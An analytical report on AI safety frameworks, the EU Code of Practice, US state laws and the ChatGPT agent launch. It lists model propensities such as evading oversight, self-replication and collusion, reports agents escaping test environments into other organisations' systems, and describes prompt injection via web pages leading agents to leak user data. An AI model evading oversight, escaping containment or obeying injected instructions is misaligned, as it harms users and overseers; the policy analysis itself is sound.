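In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), MIRI, a research institute that has long warned of AI catastrophe, compares the problem to crossing a minefield. Developers have to avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and avoid the ones they can't yet detect. MIRI finds that most frameworks attempt the first task and largely neglect the third. It adds that mature industries assume they will miss something important and allow for it.

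An allowance of this kind, like fire suppression in the Nimrod's dry bay, doesn't require knowing which hazard was missed. An AI developer's equivalent might be a limit on what an agent can reach on a network, which reduces the damage from both misuse and accidents, including kinds that nobody predicted.

### One capability in Meta's framework

Only Meta and xAI publish concrete scenarios. xAI breaks down making a biological or chemical weapon into five steps, which SaferAI considers the best risk model in any of the frameworks. Meta's three-column cyber section makes it easier to trace a test result to a harm.

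One of its entries concerns autonomous cyber operations. The capability is reliably solving complex "capture the flag" challenges at a professional level. In these contests, players break into a system set up for the contest and retrieve hidden text.

| Link | What Meta wrote | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| From test to capability | The model reliably solves complex contest challenges like a professional | How well contest results predict success on a company's live network |
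| From capability to scenario | It automates a whole attack on a fully patched network, far below the black-market price or in a short time | Who the attacker is, how many would try, and how much cheaper or faster |
| From scenario to outcome | The attack compromises a large company's systems, for instance to demand a ransom or steal critical intellectual property | How likely an attempt is to succeed |
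| From outcome to harm | Meta treats the outcome as catastrophic | How many people would suffer, or how much money they would lose |
| From scenario to threshold | The model is at the "critical" level if it would "uniquely enable" the scenario | How Meta establishes that nothing else would enable it |
| From threshold to safeguards | At the critical level, Meta limits access to a few experts, and stops development if it can't reduce the risk | What counts as a "moderate" level of risk |

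The weakest link is probably the one from outcome to harm. Criminals already extort large companies, and most of these attacks are not catastrophes. They could become catastrophic if automation allowed hundreds at once, or if the target ran hospitals. Meta may well have had something like this in mind, but the entry includes nothing after the break-in.

The link from test to capability also needs support, because a model could do very well in the contests but poorly in the scenario. Contest designers put a flaw in each puzzle for players to find. A well-defended network may have no flaw nearly as easy to find, and its staff respond when they notice an intruder.

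Meta's entry includes risk scenarios, but neither it nor any other framework has an equivalent of the three numbers in the hospital example (attempts a year, the chance of getting in, and the chance that staff fail to contain the intrusion). No company publishes scores for the probability or severity of its risk scenarios. Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of various harms from low to very high, and NVIDIA has a formula that multiplies likelihood, severity and observability, but neither connects its ratings to scenarios.

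Other developers may have done analysis they haven't published. In a passage quoted by METR, Google DeepMind says it sets its thresholds by analysing the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then defining the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow them. This is backward tracing, a sensible way to set a threshold. But DeepMind's framework doesn't lay out the paths, so an outside expert can't point to one it has missed, whereas anyone can criticise the gaps in Meta's entry because Meta published it.

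### Affordances and context

Ziosi and colleagues criticize frameworks for concentrating on capabilities and neglecting affordances. They argue that choices about configuration, access and integration shape the real risk. The criticism applies to Meta's entry too, which gives a level of skill but not whether the model is answering questions in a chat window or running commands on its own. Tests of capability can't fill this gap, in part because testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than customers later will. Most tests also cover only one model at a time, while a customer may run several together.

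SaferAI gave seven of the twelve developers 10% or less for explaining how additions after training, such as new tools, could make a model more capable. It gave ten of them 10% or less for monitoring changes outside the model, such as more skilled attackers.

Some frameworks do take context into account. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for biology covers a model that, once connected to tools and laboratory equipment, can make a dangerous biological agent without human intervention. The equipment and the absence of a person are both affordances. NVIDIA's risk categories depend on the intended use and the level of autonomy. Meta judges a model's risk in the form in which it plans to release it, whether closed, limited or with open weights, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). The Forum is an industry body whose members include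 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The bigger problem is the order of the steps. According to the Forum, developers first check whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and may then look more closely at whether a particular deployment is acceptable. A capability that has no threshold, or that stays just under one, may never reach the stage where developers consider tools and permissions. In the invented inventory, the ability to carry out long computer tasks would have been left out for this reason, even though it was half of the fraud scenario.

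### Risks that no framework owns

Some risks drop out of frameworks for reasons that have little to do with how likely they are. Andrew Maynard, who teaches at Arizona State University's Thunderbird School of Global Management and studies the risks of new technologies, calls them orphan risks. In *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (Future of Being Human, 2026), he compares documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta and identifies four filters. A risk tends to stay in a company's framework if people can measure it, it is severe enough, an auditor can check it, and managing it doesn't put the company at too great a competitive disadvantage.

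His main example is persuasion. OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, treated it as seriously as cyberattacks, with its own scale from low to critical. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion because it didn't fit a framework aimed at what the company defines as severe harm, and left it to usage policies and investigations of misuse. In May 2026 much of the same risk came back as "harmful manipulation" in a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote in response to California law and the EU's AI Act.

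Maynard sees little sign that manipulation had suddenly become more likely in between, but regulators had begun to influence the list. He uses the term "safety differential" for the gap between the risks a company selects for itself and those regulators select for it.

The dates fit his argument well, but this is one risk at one company, and Google DeepMind covers harmful manipulation in its own framework. His paper is a preprint. Fable 5, an Anthropic model, wrote the first draft, and he rewrote it over three days. That is slightly awkward for a comparison that includes Anthropic, but anyone can check the OpenAI documents.

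"Orphan" may also be too strong a word for what happened in 2025, because OpenAI recorded why it excluded manipulation and who would handle the risk. But the public lost the scale for rating that risk and the commitment to act at a given point on it, so outsiders could no longer judge how well OpenAI was handling it.

### The case for a narrow focus

The Frontier Model Forum defends short lists. It says these frameworks are especially valuable for risks with four features:

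- The model adds to the danger, and isn't just a substitute for something like a search engine.
- The harm could be severe and widespread, for example tens of billions of dollars in damage.
- There is a credible path to the harm, even if it is unlikely.
- The harm could come suddenly or be impossible to reverse.

The Forum says many developers have broader policies for risks outside these frameworks. The frameworks add further scrutiny where learning from accidents would cause too much harm, and this can include stopping a release. Halting a model over every risk in a general policy would make little sense, and staff who had to run the full procedure on fifty risks would probably handle most of them badly.

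This is a good argument for a short list, but developers should still explain why they exclude other risks. The Forum suggests using the four features to decide whether a newly found risk belongs in a framework. A developer could apply them to each domain it excludes and publish a sentence or two on each. This would also show where the test is questionable. Manipulation, for example, might well fail on suddenness because an influence campaign can take years, and readers could then argue about whether frameworks should cover slow harms.

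*FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) also explains that probabilities are scarce because frontier AI has no accident record, may fail in unprecedented ways, and interacts with society in ways that are hard to model. Meta can't reasonably be expected to put a specific probability such as 2% in its table, but Cohere's ratings, which range from low to very high, show that a developer can publish a rough ranking.

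### Comparing a model with its rivals

The first of the Forum's four features depends on marginal risk, which is how much a model changes risk compared with some baseline, while absolute risk is the total. If a model only repeats what a search engine already shows, for example, withholding it protects nobody. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the research centre GovAI, describes the marginal approach as sensible in general. Marginal risk is also usually easier to estimate than absolute risk.

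The result depends heavily on the baseline. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology compares a model with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic used a 2023 baseline for its initial assessments. But Williams and colleagues found that at least six developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) also referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of the same kind of policies, finds that developers are inconsistent about whether their baseline includes existing AI.

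Anthropic and OpenAI included clauses that let them relax their safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. They argued that an attacker would use the rival's model, so keeping their own safeguards strict would achieve little. Both companies attached conditions: they would stay more protective than the rival, OpenAI would announce the change, and Anthropic would push for regulation.

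The reasoning works best for deliberate misuse, where an attacker needs only one unguarded model. The risk of accidents, however, adds up across models. Williams and colleagues give the example of harm to users' mental health, which probably grows with the number of people using a poorly guarded product. A forum post titled *marginal risk is bs* imagines a laboratory with a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic, whose staff learn that another laboratory is just as careless. The chance of at least one pandemic in a year is about 11% with one such laboratory and about 21% with two, if their accidents are independent. Because the second laboratory nearly doubles the risk, the first one's carelessness does not excuse it.

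Misuse can also add up, because an attacker can combine two models that are good at different things. A developer also has to know that its rival's model is as capable as its own and less protected. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards while still unsure whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold. Judging a rival's model, whose safeguards may be secret, is harder.

Even if all these judgements are correct, the total risk can rise without anyone assessing it. In the hospital example, the safeguard reduced the risk to 0.0005 a year, half the developer's limit of 0.001. Suppose developers accept any model that adds no more than 10% to the risk from the riskiest model already available, and each new release adds 8%. Every release passes, but after ten of them the risk is 0.0005 × 1.08¹⁰, or about 0.00108 a year, which is over the limit. If the developers had compared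 each model with the original 0.0005, the second release would have failed because it brought the total increase to nearly 17%.

Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect, and the Forum calls it "risk creep". The Forum also points out that a fixed baseline could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if others proceed with weaker safeguards. But a developer could publish its risk estimate against a fixed year and still reserve the right to respond to rivals, which would at least let readers see how the total changes over time.

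### What has changed since the scores

xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while SaferAI was still scoring, and the scores reflect the new versions. Several of the changes made it harder to follow a capability to a harm. DeepMind's previous version had two cyber thresholds with numerical benchmarks, and the new one has a single, less precise definition. For AI research, a benchmark of roughly doubling the pace of progress in 2020–2024 became "substantially accelerating from historical rates". xAI dropped specific capability thresholds that had been in its draft. SaferAI notes that Grok 4, released a month before the final version, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber. Neither company clearly justified the changes, so outsiders can't tell whether it had learned that the old numbers were wrong or wanted more room.

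Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has changed more since then. SaferAI scored version 2.2, from May 2025. Version 3, from February 2026, removed the company's commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell short, and introduced Risk Reports. Anthropic published long explanations for the revision, and SaferAI cites them as an example for other developers to follow. The 26% score for risk identification doesn't apply to version 3.

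OpenAI's May 2026 framework closes one gap in coverage by adding harmful manipulation, though the company describes its approach to that risk as exploratory and less developed than the rest. Listing the risk is only the first step in the chain that Meta left unfinished in its hacking example.

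## What regulators require: the EU Code of Practice and US state laws

The European Union has set out most of that chain in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Developers can choose to follow it to show they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Code has three chapters, and the one on safety and security applies only to the most advanced models, which the Act calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk.

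A developer that doesn't sign the code must still meet the Act's obligations and show by other means that it does. The signatories listed on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) include Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Seven of the twelve developers that SaferAI scored have therefore accepted that chapter. Meta, which published some of the most detailed scenarios, isn't on the list.

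The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the chapter, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*. But the Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the experts warned that hundreds of models could exceed that threshold within a few years.

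### From a list of risks to a decision

The chapter calls its steps "measures". The ones that lead from a model to a decision are these.

| Measure | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| 2.1 | List the risks that could stem from the model, study their nature and sources, and identify the systemic ones. Add four risks that apply to every model |
| 2.2 | Write scenarios for each systemic risk |
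| 3.1 | Gather information that doesn't depend on the model, such as incident records and expert interviews |
| 3.2 | Test the model's capabilities, propensities, affordances or effects |
| 3.3 | Model the pathways through which the risk could lead to harm |
| 3.4 | Estimate the probability and severity of the harm |
| 4.1 | Decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, with a safety margin |
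| 4.2 | Go ahead only if it is. Otherwise restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards, and assess again |

This process is close to the ISO sequence and includes likelihood and the level of risk, both of which DHS left out of its template for the infrastructure agencies. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers must go through the process before major deployment decisions and repeat it until every identified risk is acceptable.

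Measure 2.1 has two routes for adding risks to a developer's list. Four "specified" risks are included automatically: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A developer can't drop any of them by arguing that the research is immature, as Cohere did with nuclear risks.

To identify other risks, the developer starts from the five broad types in Appendix 1.1: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The appendix gives examples, including major accidents, harm to public mental health, concentration of power and sexual images made without consent. The developer also has to consider incidents and near misses, including those involving similar models.

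The provider then uses Appendix 1.2 to help decide which of these risks are systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that use the model. Other features, such as speed and irreversibility, strengthen the case but aren't required. A slow harm can therefore be systemic under the Code, although it might fail the Frontier Model Forum's test.

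### The sources of risk in Appendix 1.3

Appendix 1.3 lists 37 possible sources of systemic risk.

| Group | Sources |
|---|---|
| Capabilities (14) | Attacking computer systems; helping people acquire or spread weapons such as CBRN; seriously and persistently infringing fundamental rights; manipulating, persuading or deceiving; operating autonomously; learning new tasks; planning over long periods; reasoning about itself, including whether someone is testing it; evading human oversight; replicating or improving itself; automating AI research; handling text, images, sound and video; using tools, including computers; controlling physical systems |
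| Propensities (10) | Misalignment with what people intend; misalignment with human values; using capabilities in harmful ways; stating false information or obscuring its sources; discriminatory bias; unreliable performance; disregard for the law; resisting changes to its goals or seeking power; colluding with other AI systems; conflict or poor coordination with them |
| Affordances and other sources (13) | Access to tools, computing power or physical systems; scalability; how the developer releases the model; level of human oversight; guardrails that attackers can remove; weights that thieves can steal; weak infrastructure security; number of users; balance between attackers and defenders; vulnerability of the setting affected; lack of explainability; interactions with other AI; inappropriate use |

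The third group is the most useful addition to what developers publish in their own frameworks, because it covers much of what Ziosi and colleagues found missing. It also covers each number in the hospital example that didn't come from the model. The ten attempts a year belong under the balance between attackers and defenders, where the appendix lists the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors. The 5% chance that staff fail to contain an intrusion belongs under the vulnerability of the setting.

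Combining each capability with each item in the third group gives 14 × 13 = 182 pairs, and adding one propensity to each pair gives 1,820 combinations. The Code doesn't require developers to go through them. Under Measure 2.1, a developer lists risks and then looks at their sources, which is backward tracing. Appendix 1.3 is a list of possible causes to consult, and developers don't have to record a disposition for every item on it.

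That keeps the work manageable, but the developer may never consider a capability that doesn't feature in any risk on its list. Measure 3.2 partly makes up for this by requiring open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for unexpected behaviour. But if the developer only adds a surprising finding to the test report, the list of risks stays as it was. The chapter allows developers to repeat the elements of analysis, and after an unexpected finding it would be sensible to return to Measure 2.1.

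### Harmful manipulation from scenario to decision

Harmful manipulation is the specified risk that US developers have been least consistent about. The Code defines it as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, particularly through multi-turn conversations and where people can't reasonably detect the influence.

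That definition still leaves out who does what to whom, so the developer has to write a scenario. Suppose that, shortly before a country's referendum, a campaign group uses a developer's API to run thousands of social media accounts, each controlled by an agent. For several weeks, the agents chat with supporters of the side that is ahead, learn each person's worries, and make up claims tailored to them. The scenario draws on three capabilities in the appendix (manipulation, long-term planning and tool use) and on the ease of running many copies at once with little human oversight. The social media company has its own duties under the EU's Digital Services Act, but those don't replace the model developer's assessment.

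When the developer chooses a test, Appendix 3 of the chapter requires it to prompt and equip the model at least as well as the people in the scenario could, and to match the tools and software that customers are likely to use. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, discusses how to apply the Code with signatories in the Signatory Taskforce. After the group's March 2026 meeting, the Office stated more explicitly that the properties developers measure must be relevant to a pathway to harm and that test settings should match the scenario.

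Many convenient tests would fail one of these conditions. An exam on the psychology of persuasion measures knowledge that the agents may not need. An experiment in which volunteers read one essay and rate their agreement measures persuasion, but it leaves out the scenario's weeks of conversation, personal details and hidden identity of the writer. A test would match the scenario more closely if people had a long exchange with an agent that had the same tools. Researchers can't ethically deceive voters before a real referendum, so some mismatch will remain. The chapter permits simulations as well as studies with people, and requires evaluators to make sure results hold outside the test. It suggests documenting how the test differs from the real world as one way to show this.

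Next come modelling and estimation. Suppose the agents contact 2 million supporters of the leading side, the platform removes half of the accounts before they have any effect, and 2% of the people still in contact change their vote:

2,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 20,000 votes.

If the leading side is ahead by 60,000 votes, 30,000 people would have to switch to produce a tie, since each switch narrows the gap by two. With these invented figures, the operation fails. The developer would also need to estimate the probability that anyone attempts it and describe the severity of a stolen referendum. Measure 3.4 allows a label such as "moderate", a matrix of likelihood and impact, or a range of percentages and euros. For this harm, the developer would probably be more honest using a label than a sum in euros.

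The safety margin in Measure 4.1 has to allow for tests that understate what a model can do, for later changes to the model or its setting, and for safeguards that people get around. In the referendum example, if the platform removes only 20% of the accounts, 32,000 people switch. If it removes half but the real effect of the conversations is 3.5%, because the test was too short to show it, 35,000 switch. Either error alone would reverse the result of the referendum, so it would not be enough for a developer to report an estimate of 20,000 votes without a safety margin.

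For the decision itself, the developer must set "systemic risk tiers", which are similar to the capability thresholds in its own framework. For each specified risk, it must define measurable tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one above the level the model has reached. A manipulation tier might be the share of people who change their minds after a week of conversation. If the developer limited new customers so tightly that the agents could contact only 20,000 people, the model would stay in the same tier, but at the same 50% removal rate, 200 votes would change instead of 20,000.

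The Code allows developers to add propensities and risk estimates to their tiers, which would solve this problem. It also requires them to justify how the tiers keep the risk acceptable. To do this properly, a developer would have to explain why a 2% effect is tolerable at one scale and not at another. SaferAI couldn't find this kind of explicit link between thresholds and harm in OpenAI's framework.

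### What the Model Report contains

The developer records all this in a Safety and Security Model Report, which it normally gives to the AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market. Measures 7.1 to 7.3 specify most of the report's content.

Under Measure 7.1, the developer describes the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances, how people have used it and are likely to use it, and how the available versions differ in risks and safeguards. Expected use includes the developer's own use of the model to build, oversee or test other models. The report must also include the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins.

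Measure 7.2 requires the developer to justify its decision to proceed by explaining why the risks are acceptable, what safety margin it used, and how it reached the decision, including any influence from outside evaluators. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. I think this last requirement is the best in the chapter. The invented developer in the first section attached such a condition to its exclusion of laboratory troubleshooting.

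Measure 7.3 deals with the evidence. Among other things, the report must contain:

- how the developer identified risks beyond the four specified ones
- its assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other products
- the results of the risk modelling, and the estimates of probability and severity
- a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and with the model's full abilities drawn out
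- all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each test
- the safeguards and their limitations.

The random samples let a reader check whether a test matched the scenario. If a developer describes a test as a realistic influence campaign and the samples show single questions with one-line answers, the AI Office can see the mismatch without running any tests. Comparing the risk with and without safeguards shows how much of the developer's argument depends on them. In the hospital example, the check on customers accounted for a twentyfold reduction, and under Measure 7.3 that figure would appear alongside whatever evidence supported it.

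A Model Report that followed these measures carefully would have most of the traceability that published frameworks lack, but the public usually won't see it. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. Under Measure 10.2, a developer publishes only a summary, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The case for withholding the full report is reasonable, since a detailed account of how to manipulate a referendum would also help someone planning to do it. But outside experts then have about as little to check as they do with Google DeepMind's unpublished pathways, so the AI Office has to do the checking.

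### Changes that reopen the assessment

A developer must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification no longer holds. Measure 7.6 gives examples:

- One of the conditions listed under Measure 7.2 has occurred.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed materially, for instance through further training, more computing power per task or access to additional tools.
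- People use the model in materially different ways, or have built it into different systems.
- The model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- New findings show that the earlier tests or the assessment were materially inaccurate.

A developer that makes the change deliberately and offers it to customers must finish a new assessment and update the report before release. Under this rule, giving a chat model a browser and a command line would normally be a reason to revisit the list of risks, even if the model itself stayed the same. British Aerospace's cooling pack on the Nimrod was a change of this kind, because it changed how an existing duct was used.

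For its most capable models, a developer must also send an updated report at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or one of two other exceptions applies. This matters because small changes can add up without any one of them being "material". The developer judges what is material, and a company that adds one minor tool a week might not count any of them.

### Where the text leaves room

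Measure 2.2, a single sentence on scenarios, requires them to be "appropriate", including in number and level of detail. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. It defines "best practice" as what developers of these models accept as best. If most of them write two vague paragraphs per risk, a company could argue that this is best practice.

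The AI Office has some answers to that argument. Developers must use state-of-the-art methods to model each risk and must build on their scenarios, which is hard if the scenarios lack detail. They have also agreed to interpret the whole chapter in light of its purpose. A minimum number of scenarios would be easy to check, but ten written to meet a quota may be worse than two good ones. I would still have preferred the Code to require developers to name an actor, a deployment surface, the steps and the harm in each scenario. Checking Meta's hacking entry against those four items would have revealed its gaps.

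The chapter also lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable. The AI Office can question the developer's justification, but the Code sets no numerical limit like those used in US aviation, so two developers with the same risk estimates could reach opposite decisions and both follow the Code.

The EU Code of Practice requires developers to describe how they identified risks and what they found. It doesn't explicitly require a reason for each risk they considered but excluded, so the AI Office may have to request one.

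The duties in the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) apply to models, not to AI systems, which are the products people build from them. In the hospital example, the agent with its network access is a system, and the danger came from combining the two. But in recital (b), part of the chapter's introduction, signatories recognise that an assessment should include the system architecture, the software around the model and the computing resources available to it, as far as a developer can reasonably foresee them.

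A recital mainly guides interpretation, but several measures turn this one into specific requirements. Tests have to match the tools the model is expected to use, changes in integration can trigger an update, and a developer that sells its own products must monitor the model inside them. The measures are weakest for products built by other companies. If a start-up unexpectedly connects a model to hospital equipment, the developer's report may not cover that use, and the hazard may first appear in an incident report.

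The chapter also lets a developer skip independent outside testing for a given risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and the developer must not foresee any materially different scenario. This avoids redundant testing of near-copies. But models that were on the market before the Code's publication can serve as references without having gone through the full process, as long as the developer knows them well and has no other grounds to think that their risks are unacceptable. The new model's exemption may therefore rest on a much less thorough assessment of the reference model.

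The timing rules leave another gap. Developers have to assess risk throughout a model's life, including during development, and the chapter's definition of "use" covers the developer's own use. But before release, they can rely on lighter tests at points they choose, such as after a certain amount of training or when a new group of users gets access. They only have to complete the full process before the model goes on the market, so a company could run a powerful agent on its own network for months without completing it.

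Developers can start from METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample document written for a hypothetical company and based mainly on the Code. METR warns that the sample may not fully comply and doesn't present it as an ideal. Some sections are placeholders for the company to fill in. Given the experience with DHS's template, readers should check what a developer has written in those sections before crediting it for including them.

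### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the obligations behind the Code for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, more than a year after the Code was published. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, so he may well have seen the requests.

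One set of questions covered safety, security, outside testing and monitoring of models after release. The other covered copyright and training data. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the safety questions went to about 10 companies and the copyright questions to about 20, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's report *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms. Mondaq reports more than 30 companies in the copyright group alone, but that figure may be the total for both groups. Virkkunen also said the Commission had sent guidance on how to carry out an outside evaluation.

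If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, require changes and, in serious cases, restrict the model in the EU. According to Mondaq, the maximum fine for ignoring a request or giving misleading answers is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, points out that the Commission had not publicly linked a recall to specific incidents before.

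Those incidents, in which agents got out of AI companies' test environments and into other organisations' systems, soon became the main subject. On 6 November, the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. The last question bears directly on completeness, because a good answer would identify the scenario missing from the earlier assessment or the safeguard it had overrated.

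Developers that follow the Code must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), a Portuguese news report, she said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. If so, stricter reporting rules would have limited effect, because developers can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

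Lawyers and politicians also disagree about whether the Act covers testing. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that legal experts are questioning how far the Commission's powers extend. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argue that current rules don't apply to research, testing or development. The Commission rejects this. Regnier said in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* that it can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a provider loses control of a model and this affects the EU's internal market. On that reading, the Act would cover a break-in at a European company during a test, but it might not cover a test that was only set up carelessly, even though an assessment is supposed to catch the problem at that earlier stage.

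The AI Office's capacity to check any of this is limited. It has around 125 staff, while the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted 200 people working on the Act, 100 of them in the AI safety unit. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk also describes, three civil society groups argue that the most demanding obligations depend on what developers declare about themselves, and call on the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims. QinetiQ's sign-off in the Nimrod case suggests that their concern is justified. By early November, the Commission was still requesting and analysing information, which Virkkunen described as the usual first step before any investigation.

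The Taskforce has meanwhile continued to work on interpretation. At the Taskforce's meeting on 17 July 2026, the AI Office presented ways to improve risk assessments using data on how people use a model, according to *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. In the referendum example, such data could replace the guess of 2 million contacts with a count of suspicious accounts. The data would come too late for the first decision to release the model, but in time for the next update of the Model Report.

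The meeting also discussed clauses, like those of Anthropic and OpenAI, that let a developer relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports the AI Office's position that developers should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. The Code itself contains some similar reasoning, since it exempts a model from the security commitment if a more capable one is already available for anyone to download.

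### The state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers a narrower range of harms. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework and, with each new model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

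The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The month-long confidence trick in the first section could qualify if the model ran it by itself and took enough money, because the crimes include theft by false pretences. The referendum campaign wouldn't obviously qualify, because manipulating voters isn't on the list. It's debatable whether the attack on the hospital group had meaningful human oversight, since a criminal chose the target but nobody approved the agent's commands. Under the EU Code, the same attack counts as cyber offence if it is large enough, whoever gives the orders.

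California's law is more specific than the Code about internal use. A large developer's framework has to cover catastrophic risks from using its models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send summaries of its assessments of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. In the invented inventory, every pair involving internal use was empty. A California developer would find it harder to leave that whole column empty, but it could still decide which capabilities to consider there.

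New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After the governor signed it, legislators amended it to closely follow California's approach, which centres on a published framework. However, developers must report incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days in most cases.

Neither California's law nor the EU Code requires an independent audit of the risk assessment. California requires developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how far outside evaluators were involved with each model, so a company that involved no one could comply by saying so. The EU Code does require qualified outside evaluators to test the model, unless it is similar to a safe earlier one or the developer searched early and found nobody suitable. But testing a model is not the same as auditing the assessment, because an evaluator can run every test correctly without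 asking whether the developer left out a scenario. A comparison with Illinois' SB 315 should first establish whether an auditor must examine the reasoning from capability to harm or only whether the company followed its own framework.

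## Two product launches: ChatGPT agent and Grok's image editing on X

Under the EU Code, giving a model new tools or building it into a different product can be a reason to reopen its risk assessment. Two companies handled such changes differently in 2025, before anyone could enforce the Code. In July, OpenAI combined two existing products into ChatGPT agent and published a long assessment with it. In December, the social network X let its users edit photographs with Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and within days people were publicly using it to undress strangers in photographs.

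### What ChatGPT agent could reach

OpenAI built ChatGPT agent from deep research, which carries out long research tasks on the web, and Operator, which uses a remote browser to click and type on websites. It added a terminal for running code and "connectors" that give the agent access to accounts such as a user's Google Drive. OpenAI also trained a new model for the product, in the same family as its earlier model o3, so the launch changed both the model and the deployment surface.

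Developers usually describe a model's tests and safeguards in a system card. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) names three hazards specific to the product. An attacker could hide instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page (prompt injection). The agent could make a mistake, such as typing private information into a form. The user could also ask it to do something harmful.

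The first two hazards depend heavily on which tool the agent is using.

| Tool | Hazard | Safeguards at launch | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual browser | A page tricks the agent into leaking data or acting against the user | The agent pauses on sensitive sites, such as a bank's, if the user stops watching | Ignored planted instructions in 95% of cases. Resisted 78% of attempts to leak data already in the conversation, and 67% of attempts to make it fetch data and leak it |
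| Text browser | The same | Automated filters | Resisted 99.5% of synthetic attacks |
| Terminal | Planted instructions use it to send data out | It can only download images and certain datasets | No separate result |
| Connected accounts | An attacker steals private files, or the agent shares them by mistake | Filters, and confirmation from the user | Passed 8 of 8 manual tests for mistaken sharing. No separate result for attacks |

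OpenAI warned that prompt injection could do more damage in ChatGPT agent than in earlier products because the agent has more tools at once. A web page can contain the injected instruction, a connected account can provide the data, and the browser can send that data out, although none of the three is very dangerous alone.

On both data theft tests, the new model did worse than the o3 version of Operator, which resisted 80% and 75% of the attempts. The tests left out the filters and other safeguards around the model, so real attacks should succeed less often, but OpenAI gave no figure for the whole system.

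Results for the other two hazards were mixed. The agent asked for confirmation in 91% of the cases where it should have, including nearly all of the most serious ones, such as payments. It refused 98.5% of tasks that invaded someone's privacy. It refused only 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, while the o3 version of Operator refused 98%.

### Why OpenAI chose "High" for biology

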